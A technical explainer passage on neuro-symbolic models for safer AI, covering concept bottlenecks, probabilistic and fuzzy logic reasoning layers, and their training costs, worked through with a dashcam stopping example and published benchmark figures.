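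An older approach extracts a symbolic description of what the finished network does. In one version that d'Avila Garcez discusses, researchers feed the network many inputs, record its answers and fit a decision tree to the resulting pairs. They can then rewrite the tree as a logical formula. For the dashcam network, the formula might be "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian".

The standard measure of such a description is its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the network. For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest version is

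fidelity = (inputs on which the description and the network agree) / (all inputs tested)

If the network and the description agree on 970 out of 1,000 images, fidelity is 97%. Accuracy, by contrast, compares answers with the truth. If the network ignores red lights in fog, a description with perfect fidelity also ignores them. The two measures still constrain each other. If the network makes the right decision 95% of the time and fidelity is 97%, the description must be right between 92% and 98% of the time.

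When the output is a set of numbers, researchers can measure how much of its variation the description accounts for. Stammer and colleagues use the explained variance

EV = 1 − var(R) / var(Y)

where Y is the teacher's output and R is the unexplained part of it. An EV of 1 means that the concepts reproduce the teacher's output exactly, and 0 means that they do no better than always predicting its average.

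How much fidelity matters depends on whether the original network keeps driving the car. If it does, and the description only explains its behavior, the explanation is wrong in 3% of cases, and nobody knows in advance which ones. If the description and detectors for its concepts take over the driving, the 3% is only a difference in behavior between the new system and the old one, and engineers can test and inspect the new system directly. Only the second arrangement gives the car a symbolic bottleneck.

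Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. If a network does something dangerous in one situation out of 10,000, a description that omits this behaviour can still have a fidelity of 99.99%.

### What passes through the layer

Most concept bottleneck models use soft concepts. The extractor computes a number ℓ for each concept, called a logit, and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function:

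p = σ(ℓ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ))

In the dashcam example, a logit of about 2.2 gives the probability of 0.9 for "red light", and a logit of about −1.4 gives the 0.2 for "pedestrian". Some models, including Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models, pass on the logits instead of the probabilities.

Soft concepts preserve the extractor's uncertainty, but a low value can be ambiguous. Knab and colleagues point out that a score near zero for "outdoors" may mean that the picture is definitely indoors, that there is little evidence of the outdoors, or that the model is uncertain. A car should probably respond differently to "there is no pedestrian" and "the camera is covered in mud". Soft values can also carry information that isn't in the concept's name.

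Hard concepts are rounded to yes or no:

h = 1 if p ≥ 0.5, otherwise h = 0

With hard concepts, the dashcam values become 1 for "red light" and 0 for "pedestrian". This makes rules easy to apply but discards the 20% chance of a pedestrian. If the light turned green, the hard version would drive off, while the soft version would still put the probability of stopping at 0.2. Engineers can reduce this risk by lowering the threshold. At 0.1, the car would treat the 0.2 as a pedestrian and stop, but it would also stop more often when no pedestrian is there.

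Concept embeddings replace each concept's single number with a vector. The network computes one vector for "present", v⁺, and another for "absent", v⁻, and mixes them according to the concept's probability:

v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

The reasoning layer gets all these vectors, which carry much more information than one number per concept. In Saralajew and colleagues' tests on CUB, embeddings raised species accuracy from 72.6% to 76.9% with the cleaned labels, and from 58.2% to 67.5% with the original ones. But some of the improvement comes from unnamed information in the vectors.

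A discrete codebook allows more than two values and still keeps them separate. It stores a vector e for each code, and the model replaces its own vector z with the nearest one:

code = the k that minimises ‖z − e_k‖

*Neural Concept Binder* (2024) uses a similar method. It divides an image into objects, then divides each object's representation into blocks for different properties. It compares each block with stored examples and gives it the code of the best match. For example, several slightly different reds might all get code 3, and a person could work out what the code means by looking at the examples stored under it.

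An extractor that outputs discrete values is harder to train. Networks learn from gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would change the error. A probability raised from 0.2 to 0.3 still rounds to 0, so the gradient is zero and the extractor can't learn from mistakes in the final decision. Several methods get around this.

The straight-through method uses the hard value h to compute the answer, but computes the gradient as if h were equal to p. In the example, the reasoning layer gets 0 for "pedestrian". If that leads to a wrong "go", training still pushes the 0.2 up. The gradient isn't strictly correct, but the method often works well enough.

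Another method is the Gumbel-sigmoid, which *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models* mentions as a way to get layers where only a few concepts are active. It adds random noise to the logit and divides by a temperature τ:

s = σ((ℓ + ln u − ln(1 − u)) / τ)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1. When τ is small, s is nearly always very close to 0 or 1, but it still changes smoothly with ℓ and so has a usable gradient. For the "pedestrian" logit of −1.4, s is close to 1 in about 20% of draws, which matches the probability. Developers often start with a high τ and lower it during training.

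With only a few concepts, the model can also enumerate every combination of hard (yes-or-no) values and weight each combination by its probability, as the earlier formula for P(stop) does. The formula changes smoothly with the probabilities, so gradients pass through it even though the values in each combination are hard.

Finally, developers can train the extractor only on concept labels and round its output afterwards, so no gradient has to cross the discrete step.

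### Training the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train a concept extractor g and a reasoning layer f. Here x is an input, c its true concept values and y the correct answer. L_C is the error on the concepts, L_Y is the error on the answer, and each sum is over the training examples.

- Independent: g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and f separately minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y).
- Sequential: train g in the same way, then choose f to minimise Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
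- Joint: choose f and g together to minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)].

Suppose the dashcam extractor often gives pedestrians a value of only 0.2 at night. An independently trained reasoning layer has been trained only on true values, so it treats 0.2 as a sign that probably nobody is there. With sequential training, the layer can learn that 0.2 means a pedestrian may be there. Joint training can also change what the extractor's "pedestrian" value responds to, if that improves the driving decisions. The weight given to the concept labels is λ. As λ approaches zero, the result is an ordinary network trained without the labels, and a very large λ gives much the same result as sequential training.

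The researchers used a large image network, Inception-v3, with a single linear layer on top for the birds, and the smaller ResNet-18 with a three-layer network on top for the knees. The knee task was to predict the severity of arthritis on a four-level scale, and the errors below are root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives large mistakes extra weight.

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes | Error in arthritis grade | Error in knee concepts |
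| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | – | 0.441 | – |

On the X-rays, all three bottleneck versions had slightly lower errors than the ordinary network and needed much less training data to reach the same accuracy. On the birds, their errors were between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points higher. Koh and colleagues also trained an ordinary network to predict the attributes as a side task, without making its answer depend on them, and its error was only 16.2%. So the attribute labels helped even without a bottleneck, and forcing the decision through them added somewhat more error than the table shows.

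The difference between the tasks makes sense because doctors use most of the ten knee concepts to assign the grade, while the 112 attributes describe a bird only roughly.

Joint training can make a model worse at detecting the concepts, even though it looks like the best choice in the table. Saralajew and colleagues tried it on a model that had to detect each concept from a small patch of the image. Species accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%. The size of the drop probably depends on λ and on how much of the image each concept detector can use.

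Independent training is attractive for safety because the reasoning layer learns what the true concepts imply. If an engineer corrects "pedestrian" to 1, that value means what it meant in training. Knab and colleagues note that independent training generally makes corrections more effective, but requires concept labels for training both parts. A hand-written rule has the same advantage, since its author also uses "pedestrian" to mean an actual pedestrian.

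Accuracy at identifying bird species has not improved much since 2020. In Saralajew and colleagues' 2026 tests, a jointly trained model was 72.6% accurate, compared with 80.1% for Koh and colleagues' best bottleneck model, though the newer tests used a smaller network. The bigger change is that developers can now build these models for large datasets with no concept labels. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) reports that one such model reached 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing would get 0.1%.

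Bottleneck models also now perform almost as well as comparable black boxes on some tasks. Stammer and colleagues' model matched or beat its teacher on most of their six image datasets and came within two percentage points on the others. This is good evidence that a short list of concepts can be enough for classification, but weaker evidence about driving a car or answering questions. Knab and colleagues found that more than 80% of the papers they surveyed dealt only with images, and that most models choose one label per input.

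### Scenes with several objects

A single list of concepts for a whole image doesn't record which object has which property. Suppose the list contains "pedestrian", "car" and "on the road". All three are present if a car is driving past someone on the pavement, and also if the person is standing in the road next to a car parked on the pavement. A self-driving car should respond differently to the two scenes, but the concept values are identical.

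Object-centred bottlenecks compute concepts for each object. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) first uses an existing object detector to draw boxes around possible objects. The system discards boxes that are too small, too large, too uncertain or mostly duplicates of others. It then cuts out each remaining box and computes the same list of concepts for every cut-out and for the whole image.

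A linear reasoning layer needs an input of fixed length, so the system has to combine these lists. If c_ij is the value of concept j for object i, with the whole image counted as one more object, some options are

max: the largest c_ij over all i

sum: c_1j + c_2j + …

count: the number of objects i for which c_ij is not zero

The best option depends on the task. The paper's own benchmark sorts photographs by logical rules, and one of its categories is "Pair of Pets". A photograph of one dog may have the same maximum for "dog" as a photograph of two, but the count differs. The system did better than bottlenecks that used only the whole image.

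But all these options merge the objects again. In the road example, the maximum still shows that there is a pedestrian and a car, and that something is on the road, but not which one. Placing the lists end to end keeps the objects separate but makes the input long. With 200 concepts and up to 10 objects, it would have 2,200 values, including 200 for the whole image.

A reasoning layer that uses logic rather than a weighted sum can work with separate objects directly. Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026), in *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning*, use slot attention, a method in which a fixed number of slots compete for parts of the image until each slot represents roughly one object. Small networks then predict each slot's properties, such as colour and shape, and the system keeps the most likely value of each. It outputs a list of facts like color(obj1, red). An engineer could use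 such facts in a rule like "stop if any object is a pedestrian and that same object is on the road".

Labelling every object in every image would take even more work than labelling whole images, so Tiwari and colleagues also train the system to reconstruct its input images, which lets it learn from unlabelled ones. They used labels for between 1% and 15% of the training images. For CLEVR, a set of 70,000 computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, 1% is 700 images. A separate logic program that used the resulting facts was about as accurate as systems that learned everything together. However, these scenes were very tidy, and the one real-world test used photographs of skin lesions, so it is not yet known how well the method works on images of a busy street.

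### Testing whether the vocabulary is complete

A vocabulary is complete for a task if it preserves all the information in the input that matters for the answer. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, express this as

I(Y; C) ≈ I(Y; X)

where X is the input, C the concepts and Y the answer. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, usually in bits. Put differently, once you know the concepts, the image shouldn't tell you anything more about the answer.

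Suppose a car meets four equally common situations: a clear road, a red light, a pedestrian and a fallen tree. It should stop in all but the first. Before the car sees the road, the uncertainty about the right decision is about 0.81 bits, and a good enough image removes all of it. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "red light" and "pedestrian". Half the time both are absent, and the road is equally likely to be clear or blocked by a tree, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average over all four situations is 0.5 bits, so the concepts provide only about 0.31 of the 0.81 bits. Adding "obstacle" to the vocabulary provides the rest.

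Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for real photographs, so researchers use substitutes. One is to train a classifier on the true concept labels alone, without the images. If it does badly, either the concepts are insufficient or the labels are poor. Saralajew and colleagues did this with the original labels for each bird photo, and their best classifier identified only 37.5% of the birds. Models that see the photos identify more than 70%, so they must be using something that isn't in those labels. It could be legitimate detail, such as the exact shade of a wing, or information that has nothing to do with the named attributes. The cleaned labels would be useless for this test, because each species has a unique combination and a classifier could memorise all 200.

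Without human labels, developers can compare the bottleneck with a black-box classifier that uses the same underlying network. Stammer and colleagues track explained variance as they add concepts. If it levels off well below 1, the concepts probably leave out something the classifier uses, but a high value only shows that they cover what the classifier has learned.

High accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model's concepts are meaningful. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the vocabulary of a label-free model with random strings such as "yeoxs", and the model still identified more than 85% of images from 100 ImageNet categories. It did just as well with a list of terms from Roman law.

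The explanation is simple algebra. In many label-free models, a matrix A turns the network's representation z into concept scores, and another matrix B turns those scores into an answer. The answer is therefore

B(Az) = (BA)z

and BA is just another matrix. If there are enough concepts, B can undo whatever A did, and the model becomes an ordinary linear classifier with meaningless labels in the middle. Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step to the concept extractor so that the two matrices no longer merge, and report that accuracy then depends on the choice of concepts. This may not solve the problem completely, since a picture's similarity to a random string can still contain some information about the picture. But anyone can repeat the experiment with random strings, and it would be a good routine check for any label-free model.

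They also propose a test that developers can run before training. A vision-language model scores every concept for an image, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive shares q that add up to 1. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ q ln q

If 100 concepts all respond equally, H is about 4.6. If only five respond, all equally, it is about 1.6. A low average across images suggests that a few concepts clearly stand out in each one, as they should if the list is relevant. This helps detect an irrelevant list, but not missing concepts. A list that includes "red light" and "pedestrian" could have a very low average H even if it has no concept for a fallen tree.

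A longer list of concepts is less likely to have gaps but is harder to read. Stammer and colleagues deal with this partly by letting the model use fewer concepts on easy inputs. They put the concepts in a fixed order and train the reasoning layer to work with the first concepts on the list, however many it is given. The model can then stop as soon as it is confident enough. It needed two concepts to identify a gorilla with 90% confidence, but 14 to reach 95% on a difficult picture of a polar bear.

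The most serious limitation for safety is that these tests mostly measure averages. Suppose that fallen trees appear in only one scene out of 10,000, and the other three situations are equally common. Leaving out "obstacle" loses about 0.001 bits of the 0.92 bits that matter for the decision. No accuracy test of ordinary size would detect the difference. To find such gaps, engineers have to collect rare cases deliberately, for example from crash reports, and check whether any two scenes that need different decisions have the same concept values.

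## Adding a reasoning layer with explicit rules

After a model extracts concepts, it must turn them into a decision. Koh and colleagues let their models learn that step from data. Engineers who want to know in advance how a car will respond to a red light can write the rules themselves. But such rules apply to concepts that are either true or false, and a concept extractor usually outputs probabilities.

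### From concept probabilities to an answer

The most direct solution is to go through every possible combination of concept values and check which answer the rules allow with it. The probability of an answer is then the total probability of all the combinations that allow it. Marconato and colleagues give a formula equivalent to

P(y | x) = (1/Z) Σ_c 1[c and y obey K] × P(c | x)

Here x is the input, y an answer, c one combination of concept values and K the set of rules. The term in square brackets is 1 if the combination and the answer obey the rules and 0 otherwise, so forbidden cases contribute nothing. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1.

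The dashcam model's 0.92 for "stop" fits this formula. It is the sum of the probabilities of the three combinations that require the car to stop: a red light alone (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), a pedestrian alone (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02) and both together (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18).

Researchers usually test these methods by having a model add handwritten digits from a collection called MNIST. The concepts are the digits, and the only rule is that the answer equals their sum. Suppose the extractor thinks the first digit is a 3 (0.8) or an 8 (0.2), and the second a 5 (0.9) or a 6 (0.1). If the two digits are independent, the probabilities are:

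| First digit | Second digit | Probability | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 9 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 13 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 14 |

Each sum in this table comes from a single pair of digits, but often several pairs give the same sum. In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) use an example where the first image is a 0 with probability 0.8 and a 1 with probability 0.1, and the second is a 0 with probability 0.2 and a 1 with probability 0.6. The sum is 1 if the digits are 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5. The calculation can ignore digits above 1 because no pair containing one sums to 1.

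Z matters when the rules exclude some combinations regardless of the answer. Suppose the dashcam model also has a "green light" concept, and a rule forbids the light from being red and green at once. If the extractor outputs 0.7 for red and 0.6 for green, the forbidden combination has a probability of 0.42, which leaves 0.58 for everything else. Red alone has 0.28, or 0.48 after dividing by 0.58. With no pedestrian around, the car would stop with probability 0.48, even though the extractor gave "red light" 0.7. This answer obeys every rule, but it isn't obviously a good one. When this much of the probability falls on impossible combinations, it would be sensible to treat that as a warning that the extractor is unreliable on that input.

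### Training on the answer alone

As in the original DeepProbLog demonstration, the true sum alone can train the digit recogniser. Suppose the true sum in the example is 13. The model assigned 13 a probability of 0.18, so its error is −ln 0.18, or about 1.7. The only pair in the table that adds up to 13 is 8 and 5, so to reduce the error, the network has to raise the probability that the first image is an 8, although nobody has labelled it as one.

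In mathematical terms, the training signal passes through the rule by the chain rule of calculus. If L is the error, P the probability of the true sum, p_i the digit probabilities and θ a weight in the network, then

dL/dθ = dL/dP × Σ_i (∂P/∂p_i × ∂p_i/∂θ)

The term ∂P/∂p_i comes from the addition rule. For "the first digit is 8" it equals 0.9, the probability that the second digit is 5, which would make the sum 13. For "the first digit is 3" it is zero, since no single digit added to 3 makes 13. The probabilities for each image must sum to 1, so raising the probability of 8 lowers the probability of 3.

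At the start of training, the network gives every digit roughly the same probability. Some sums determine both digits, because 0 can only be 0 + 0 and 18 can only be 9 + 9. Once the network recognises zeros, it can infer that if a pair contains a zero and adds up to 4, the other image is a 4.

Manhaeve and colleagues compared this approach with an ordinary network that predicted the sum directly from the two images. The table shows the share of correct sums on new images.

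| Training pairs | Ordinary network | Network with the addition rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

The rule helps most when data is scarce, though results with 300 pairs varied a lot between runs. The researchers say the rule helps because the ordinary network has to learn 100 combinations of digits, while the network with the rule only has to learn ten digits.

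Rules can also describe how the data might be wrong. In another experiment, the researchers replaced 80% of the training sums with random numbers. The ordinary network then got 9% of the test sums right, and the one with the addition rule got 46%. When they added a rule that a training sum might be random, with a probability the model had to learn, accuracy rose to 73%. The model estimated that 80.3% of the training sums were random.

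Training on sums alone doesn't guarantee that the network learns the right digits, because wrong digits can also give right sums.

### Four ways to use the rules

DeepProbLog, the system in these experiments, uses probabilistic logic. For each question, it does the following:

1. It selects the rules that could affect the answer.
2. It runs the network to get the concept probabilities.
3. It computes the probability of the answer with the summation formula.

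These steps are the same in training and in use, so the rules are always between the concepts and the answer. An answer that contradicts the rules gets a probability of exactly zero.

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into an output layer that fits onto any network. In *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, they report that its predictions always satisfied the rules on tasks such as finding paths and ranking preferences. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) extends the approach to continuous quantities, which could help with rules about speed or distance.

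The semantic loss, introduced earlier, uses the same sum, but only as a training penalty. Developers give it a weight w and add it to the usual error:

total error = ordinary error + w × semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, measured how much difference the penalty makes. They trained a network to mark which connections formed the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with some connections missing. Without the penalty, it got 86% of the individual connections right, but only 7% of its outputs were valid paths. With the penalty, 70% were valid, though 30% still broke the rule. The share of completely correct paths rose from 6% to 29%.

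The penalty may make little difference when the rules are less restrictive. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) reports tests of the semantic loss with rules that language models wrote. When those rules matched the intended ones, the loss raised F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) by an average of at most 0.02. The gain on Sudoku, where the rules exclude nearly every possible grid, was between 0.11 and 0.15.

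Fuzzy logic gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic. The best-known system is Logic Tensor Networks, which by default uses these operations:

a and b = ab

a or b = a + b − ab

not a = 1 − a

For the dashcam rule, "red light or pedestrian" has a truth value of 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92, the same as before. But the two methods differ on "red light or red light", which means the same as "red light" but gets 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.99 in fuzzy logic instead of 0.9. Two engineers could therefore write equivalent rules and get different models. Xu and colleagues found this problem with another fuzzy logic when they tried two reasonable ways of writing the rule that an image belongs to exactly one category. One always had a truth value of 1 and the other stayed close to 1, so the network couldn't learn from either.

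Fuzzy logic also needs a way to score a rule over many examples. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives the usual formula for "for all". If u₁ to u_n are the truth values of the rule on n examples, the score is

1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − u_i)^p)^(1/p)

The number p controls how strict the score is. Suppose a rule is completely true on nine images and completely false on the tenth. With p = 1 the score is 0.90, with p = 2 it is 0.68, and with p = 6 it is 0.32. Training raises the score, but a model can still score fairly well while occasionally breaking the rule.

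When producing an answer, Logic Tensor Networks first pick the most probable combination of concepts, then the answer that best satisfies the rules. This normally rules out forbidden answers, but Marconato and colleagues point out that the output can still be inconsistent if the most probable concepts already break a rule. In the example with the lights, the most probable combination is red and green together, which breaks a rule whatever the answer. Some newer fuzzy systems add a layer that makes every output comply with the rules.

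Abductive learning works backwards from the correct answer. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018), an early paper on the method, describes it as a kind of trial and error. In training, it works roughly like this:

1. The network predicts the most likely concepts, say 3 and 5.
2. The reasoner checks whether they give the true answer. If the true sum is 13, they don't.
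3. It lists the combinations that do: 4 + 9, 5 + 8, 6 + 7, 7 + 6, 8 + 5 and 9 + 4.
4. It picks the one closest to the prediction, here 8 + 5, which changes only one digit.
5. The network trains on 8 and 5 as if a person had supplied those labels.

The fourth step can pick the wrong explanation. If the true sum were 9, changing one digit could give either 3 + 6 or 4 + 5. The network's probabilities favour 3 + 6, but they might be wrong. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) warns that a wrong choice becomes a wrong label, which later rounds of training can reinforce. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) studies when training gets stuck on one explanation in this way.

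In use, a model trained by abductive learning predicts its concepts and applies the rules to them, so the rules still determine the answer.

| Method | What the rules do in training | Do they act when the model runs? | A forbidden answer is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilistic logic | Turn concept probabilities into answer probabilities | Yes | Impossible |
| Semantic loss | Penalise concepts that don't fit the answer | No | Only discouraged |
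| Logic Tensor Networks | Score how true the rules are | Yes | Usually excluded, but possible if the likeliest concepts conflict |
| Abductive learning | Correct the predicted concepts | Yes | Impossible |

For safety, the semantic loss is clearly the weakest of the four, unless something else checks the output. Choosing between the others is harder. Abductive learning and Logic Tensor Networks don't have to sum over every combination, which can make them faster, but Marconato and colleagues note that they are more likely to get stuck on poor solutions during training. Unlike probabilistic logic, they also use only one set of concepts when they run, so they lose information such as a 20% chance of a pedestrian, just as hard concepts do.

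### The cost of exact reasoning

Adding two single digits involves only 100 combinations, but adding two four-digit numbers involves 100 million, and a 9-by-9 Sudoku grid with a digit in every cell has 10⁸¹. Each combination is easy to check, but the summation formula may need an enormous number of checks.

In general, this calculation is #P-hard, as *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) points out. Problems in the class #P ask how many solutions exist, which can be much harder than finding one. No known algorithm solves all of them efficiently, so any exact method is likely to be extremely slow for some sets of rules.

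DeepProbLog and the semantic loss avoid listing every combination by compiling the rules into a circuit. The dashcam rule shows how this works. Replacing "or" with a plus sign in "red light or pedestrian" gives 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, which can't be a probability, because it counts the case with both twice. The compiler therefore rewrites the rule as "red light, or no red light and a pedestrian". These cases don't overlap, so "or" can become addition and "and" can become multiplication:

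0.9 + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.92

The result is an arithmetic circuit, a fixed network of sums and products. Its running time is proportional to its size, and the system can reuse it with new probabilities. For single-digit addition, 19 circuits are enough, one for each possible sum.

But the circuit itself can become huge. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) reports 776 nodes for adding one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two-digit numbers and 1,015,867 for three-digit numbers. Marra and colleagues note that in the worst case, the circuit's size grows exponentially with the length of the rules.

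How hard a problem is depends on how its parts constrain each other, as well as on the number of combinations. In *EM-NeSy*, Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026) used exact reasoning to train a model to add two 100-digit numbers, which have 10²⁰⁰ combinations. Their method, belief propagation, passes probabilities between connected parts of a problem. It suits addition because each column affects the next only through the carry, so the reasoner can handle one column at a time. The same method failed on 9-by-9 Sudoku, where every cell belongs to a row, a column and a box that constrain each other in loops. A driving model with a few dozen concepts and short, mostly separate rules would probably be much closer to addition than to Sudoku.

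### Making the reasoning faster

One remedy is to run the circuits on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that neural networks already use. Circuits used to run badly on GPUs because the connections in a circuit are sparse and irregular. Maene and colleagues sort the nodes into layers, so that the GPU can compute a whole layer at once. One pass through the training data for single-digit addition took 242 seconds with DeepProbLog and 1.3 seconds with their version. Another task, finding paths on maps from the video game Warcraft, used a circuit of over a million nodes. The circuit's part of a training step fell from 11.5 seconds to 1.6 milliseconds. The neural network's part took 2.8 milliseconds, so the circuit was no longer the slowest part of training. This method speeds up large circuits, but it doesn't help when a circuit is too big to build.

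Another remedy is to avoid building the circuit and stop as soon as the answer is precise enough. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) starts with no concepts fixed and checks whether the unfixed ones could still change the answer. If they could, it fixes one more concept and checks again.

In the dashcam example, it might fix "red light" first. If there is a red light, the car must stop whether or not there is a pedestrian, which settles 0.9 of the probability. The other 0.1 is undecided, so the probability of "stop" must be between 0.9 and 1. If the car stops whenever that probability is above 0.5, the calculation can end here. Otherwise, checking for a pedestrian splits the remaining 0.1 into 0.02 for "stop" and 0.08 for "go", which gives the exact answer of 0.92.

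If the concept probabilities are right, the exact value lies between the bounds at every point in the computation. To get within ε of that value, the method can stop once the bounds are no more than 2ε apart and report the midpoint. This is attractive for safety because the maximum error is known. Systems that keep only the most likely explanations, such as Scallop, don't directly control that error.

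A third approach trains a neural network to imitate the reasoner. A-NeSI, the main example, is very fast once trained but gives no such bounds. Valentin and colleagues tested it against their own method by having both add numbers of different lengths. The table shows how often each system got the whole sum right.

| System | 2-digit numbers | 4-digit numbers | 8-digit numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
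| DeepProbLog | 91.0% | Timed out | Timed out |
| DPNL, exact | 91.0% | 83.2% | Timed out |
| DPNL with a time limit | 91.2% | 82.7% | 72.3% |
| A-NeSI, best version | 89.5% | 65.8% | 70.2% |

With four-digit numbers, the time limit cut the reasoning time per training example from 6.1 seconds to 0.27, with almost no loss of accuracy. With eight-digit numbers, A-NeSI took 0.01 to 0.04 seconds, while DPNL took 1.9 seconds and its accuracy varied widely between runs. The four-digit comparison is also somewhat unfair to A-NeSI, because its developers reached 92.6% accuracy on that task with much longer training.

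The time limit has to be long enough. In judging whether 4-by-4 Sudoku grids were valid, accuracy was 53% with a limit of 0.06 seconds, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 88% with a limit of 0.08 seconds. On 9-by-9 grids, the exact method timed out, but the version with a time limit reached 76%, compared with 72% for A-NeSI. Both used a pretrained digit recogniser.

A learned approximation seems more suitable for training than for deployment. If it replaced the rules while the car was driving, the one part of the design that was supposed to contain readable rules would contain an unreadable network. A-NeSI can reduce this problem by adding a symbolic check that removes impossible combinations.

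The remaining option is sampling, where the system draws random combinations from the network's probabilities and checks which ones fit the true answer. In the digit example, about 18% of the draws would add up to 13. Sampling can work well on small problems. On a leaf-identification task with at most 120 combinations, Valentin and colleagues found that a sampling method called REINFORCE reached 79.6% accuracy in under seven minutes, while their exact method reached 80.8% in about ten. But on large problems such as Sudoku, nearly every draw is useless because a random grid almost never obeys the rules.

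Seibt and colleagues therefore also give partial credit, weighting a sample by the share of rules it satisfies. On 12-by-12 Warcraft maps, this method found the right path 98.8% of the time after seven minutes of training. A-NeSI reached 99.0% but took more than seven hours. On 30-by-30 maps, partial credit averaged only 70% and varied widely between runs, while a slower method that repeatedly calls a path-finding solver reached 93%. On 9-by-9 Sudoku, partial credit did barely better than guessing. Sampling therefore takes little compute, but its results become unreliable as problems grow.

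### Why the reasoner need not be differentiable

Training needs gradients for the network's weights, but it can get them without differentiating the reasoning procedure. This is useful because most solvers for logic and planning problems make discrete choices, which block gradients in the same way as rounding a concept to yes or no. Marra and colleagues list the assumption that the reasoner must be differentiable among the field's misconceptions.

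Seibt and colleagues do this with expectation–maximisation, a statistical method from the 1970s. It alternates between two steps:

1. The reasoner uses the true answer to work out how likely each combination of concepts now is.
2. The network trains on these probabilities as if they were labels.

In the earlier example, the digits in the two images sum to 1. Before the sum is known, 0 + 1 has a probability of 0.48 and 1 + 0 has a probability of 0.02. Only these two pairs sum to 1, so once the sum is known, their probabilities become 0.48/0.5 = 0.96 and 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. The network then trains on the first image with a target of 96% zero and 4% one.

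The resulting gradient is the same as before. Let p be the probability that the first image is a zero, currently 0.8. Differentiating through the addition rule gives

−0.6/0.5 = −1.2

where 0.6 is the probability that the second image is a one and 0.5 is the probability of the true sum. Training on the new labels gives

−0.96/0.8 = −1.2

Seibt and colleagues prove that the two gradients are always equal when the reasoning is exact. In the second calculation, the reasoner only has to supply the number 0.96, which it can compute by any method.

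This can also save time and memory. With 100-digit numbers, training took 8.5 minutes instead of 36, and peak memory fell from 91 to 36 gigabytes. The model got only about 9% of these sums right, against 12% for the standard method, but both scores varied enough between runs that the difference means little. The scores are low mostly because each sum requires reading 200 digits. A network that reads each digit correctly 99% of the time will get all 200 right only about 13% of the time.

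The guarantee of equal gradients doesn't cover approximate reasoning. When the researchers kept only the single most likely combination instead of all the probabilities, accuracy on four-digit numbers fell from 93% to 33% and varied widely between runs. Abductive learning doesn't need a differentiable reasoner either, but it also commits to one explanation, so it may have the same problem.

Other methods get a training signal from a solver without access to its internal steps. I-MLE, the slower method that reached 93% on the large Warcraft maps, runs the solver several times on slightly altered inputs and learns from how the solutions change. DPNL doesn't need to do this, because the probability it computes is a sum of products of the network's outputs. That sum is differentiable even if the procedure that chooses the products is not.

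Safety engineers benefit because they can keep the rules in their original form. A carmaker that already has a trusted solver for traffic rules could use it to train a concept extractor, without translating the rules into fuzzy logic and risking a change in their meaning.

The carmaker could also use different reasoners for training and driving. Marra and colleagues suggest that approximate signals that take little computation may be enough for training, while certifying a decision at run time may require much more. They cite work on protein design in which the model learns with an approximation computed on small parts of a protein at a time, so it can train on examples with several thousand interacting amino acids. When the model designs a protein, an exact solver applies the constraints.

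## Checking that concepts mean what their names say

If a model learns its concepts from final answers alone, people don't have to label them. But then only the rules connect the name "pedestrian" to actual pedestrians, and rules are often too loose to do that. A reasoning shortcut is a grounding that links a concept variable to the wrong thing but still gives right answers and obeys every rule.

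### Right decisions from wrong concepts

The rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian" allows several shortcuts. For example, if the "red light" variable responded to both red lights and pedestrians, and the "pedestrian" variable never responded to anything, the car would still stop whenever it should. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), an early formal study of the problem, showed that a model can reach high accuracy on the BDD-OIA dashcam images while confusing pedestrians with red lights.

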